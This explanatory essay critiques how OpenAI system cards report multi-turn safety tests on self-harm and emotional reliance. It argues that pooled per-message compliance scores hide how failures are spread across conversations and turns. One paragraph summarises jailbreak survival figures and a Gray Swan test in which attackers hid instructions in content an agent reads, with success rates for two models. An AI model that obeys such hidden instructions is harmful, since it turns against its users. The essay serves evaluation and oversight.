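Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user talks with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm and responds to what it writes. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says the tests are meant to find problems that emerge only in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the tests and reports improvement on all three topics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, still includes them. The score published in the GPT-5.4 and Astra cards is the share of the model's messages that follow policy, pooled over all turns.

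Two models can have the same percentage of messages that follow policy but fail in very different numbers of conversations. Suppose each model holds 1,000 conversations of 20 turns, and 98% of its messages follow policy, so each writes 400 bad messages. If one model's bad messages fall in 400 different conversations, 40% of its conversations contain a failure. If the other model's bad messages all fall in the same 20 conversations, only 2% do. The percentage also doesn't show whether the bad messages came at turn 2 or turn 19.

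OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in long conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell how many responses are still unsafe. The update also lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one chat to the next. For a user whose crisis spans several chats, counting turns from the start of each chat would make a late failure look like an early one.

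OpenAI publishes results by number of attempts. For some jailbreak tests, the Astra card gives the chance that the model withstands all n attacks, as a function of n. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in content that an agent would read. Within 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These survival and cumulative failure figures are measured over attempts, so they show how a model holds up against someone who keeps trying, but not whether a single conversation becomes riskier as it gets longer.

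The text of OpenAI's posts and system cards from August 2025 to September 2026 gives no hazard or survival rate by turn. OpenAI could provide both from its simulated-user tests without running them again, because it already checks every message. It would only have to publish, for each turn, the number of conversations still at risk and the number that failed for the first time.
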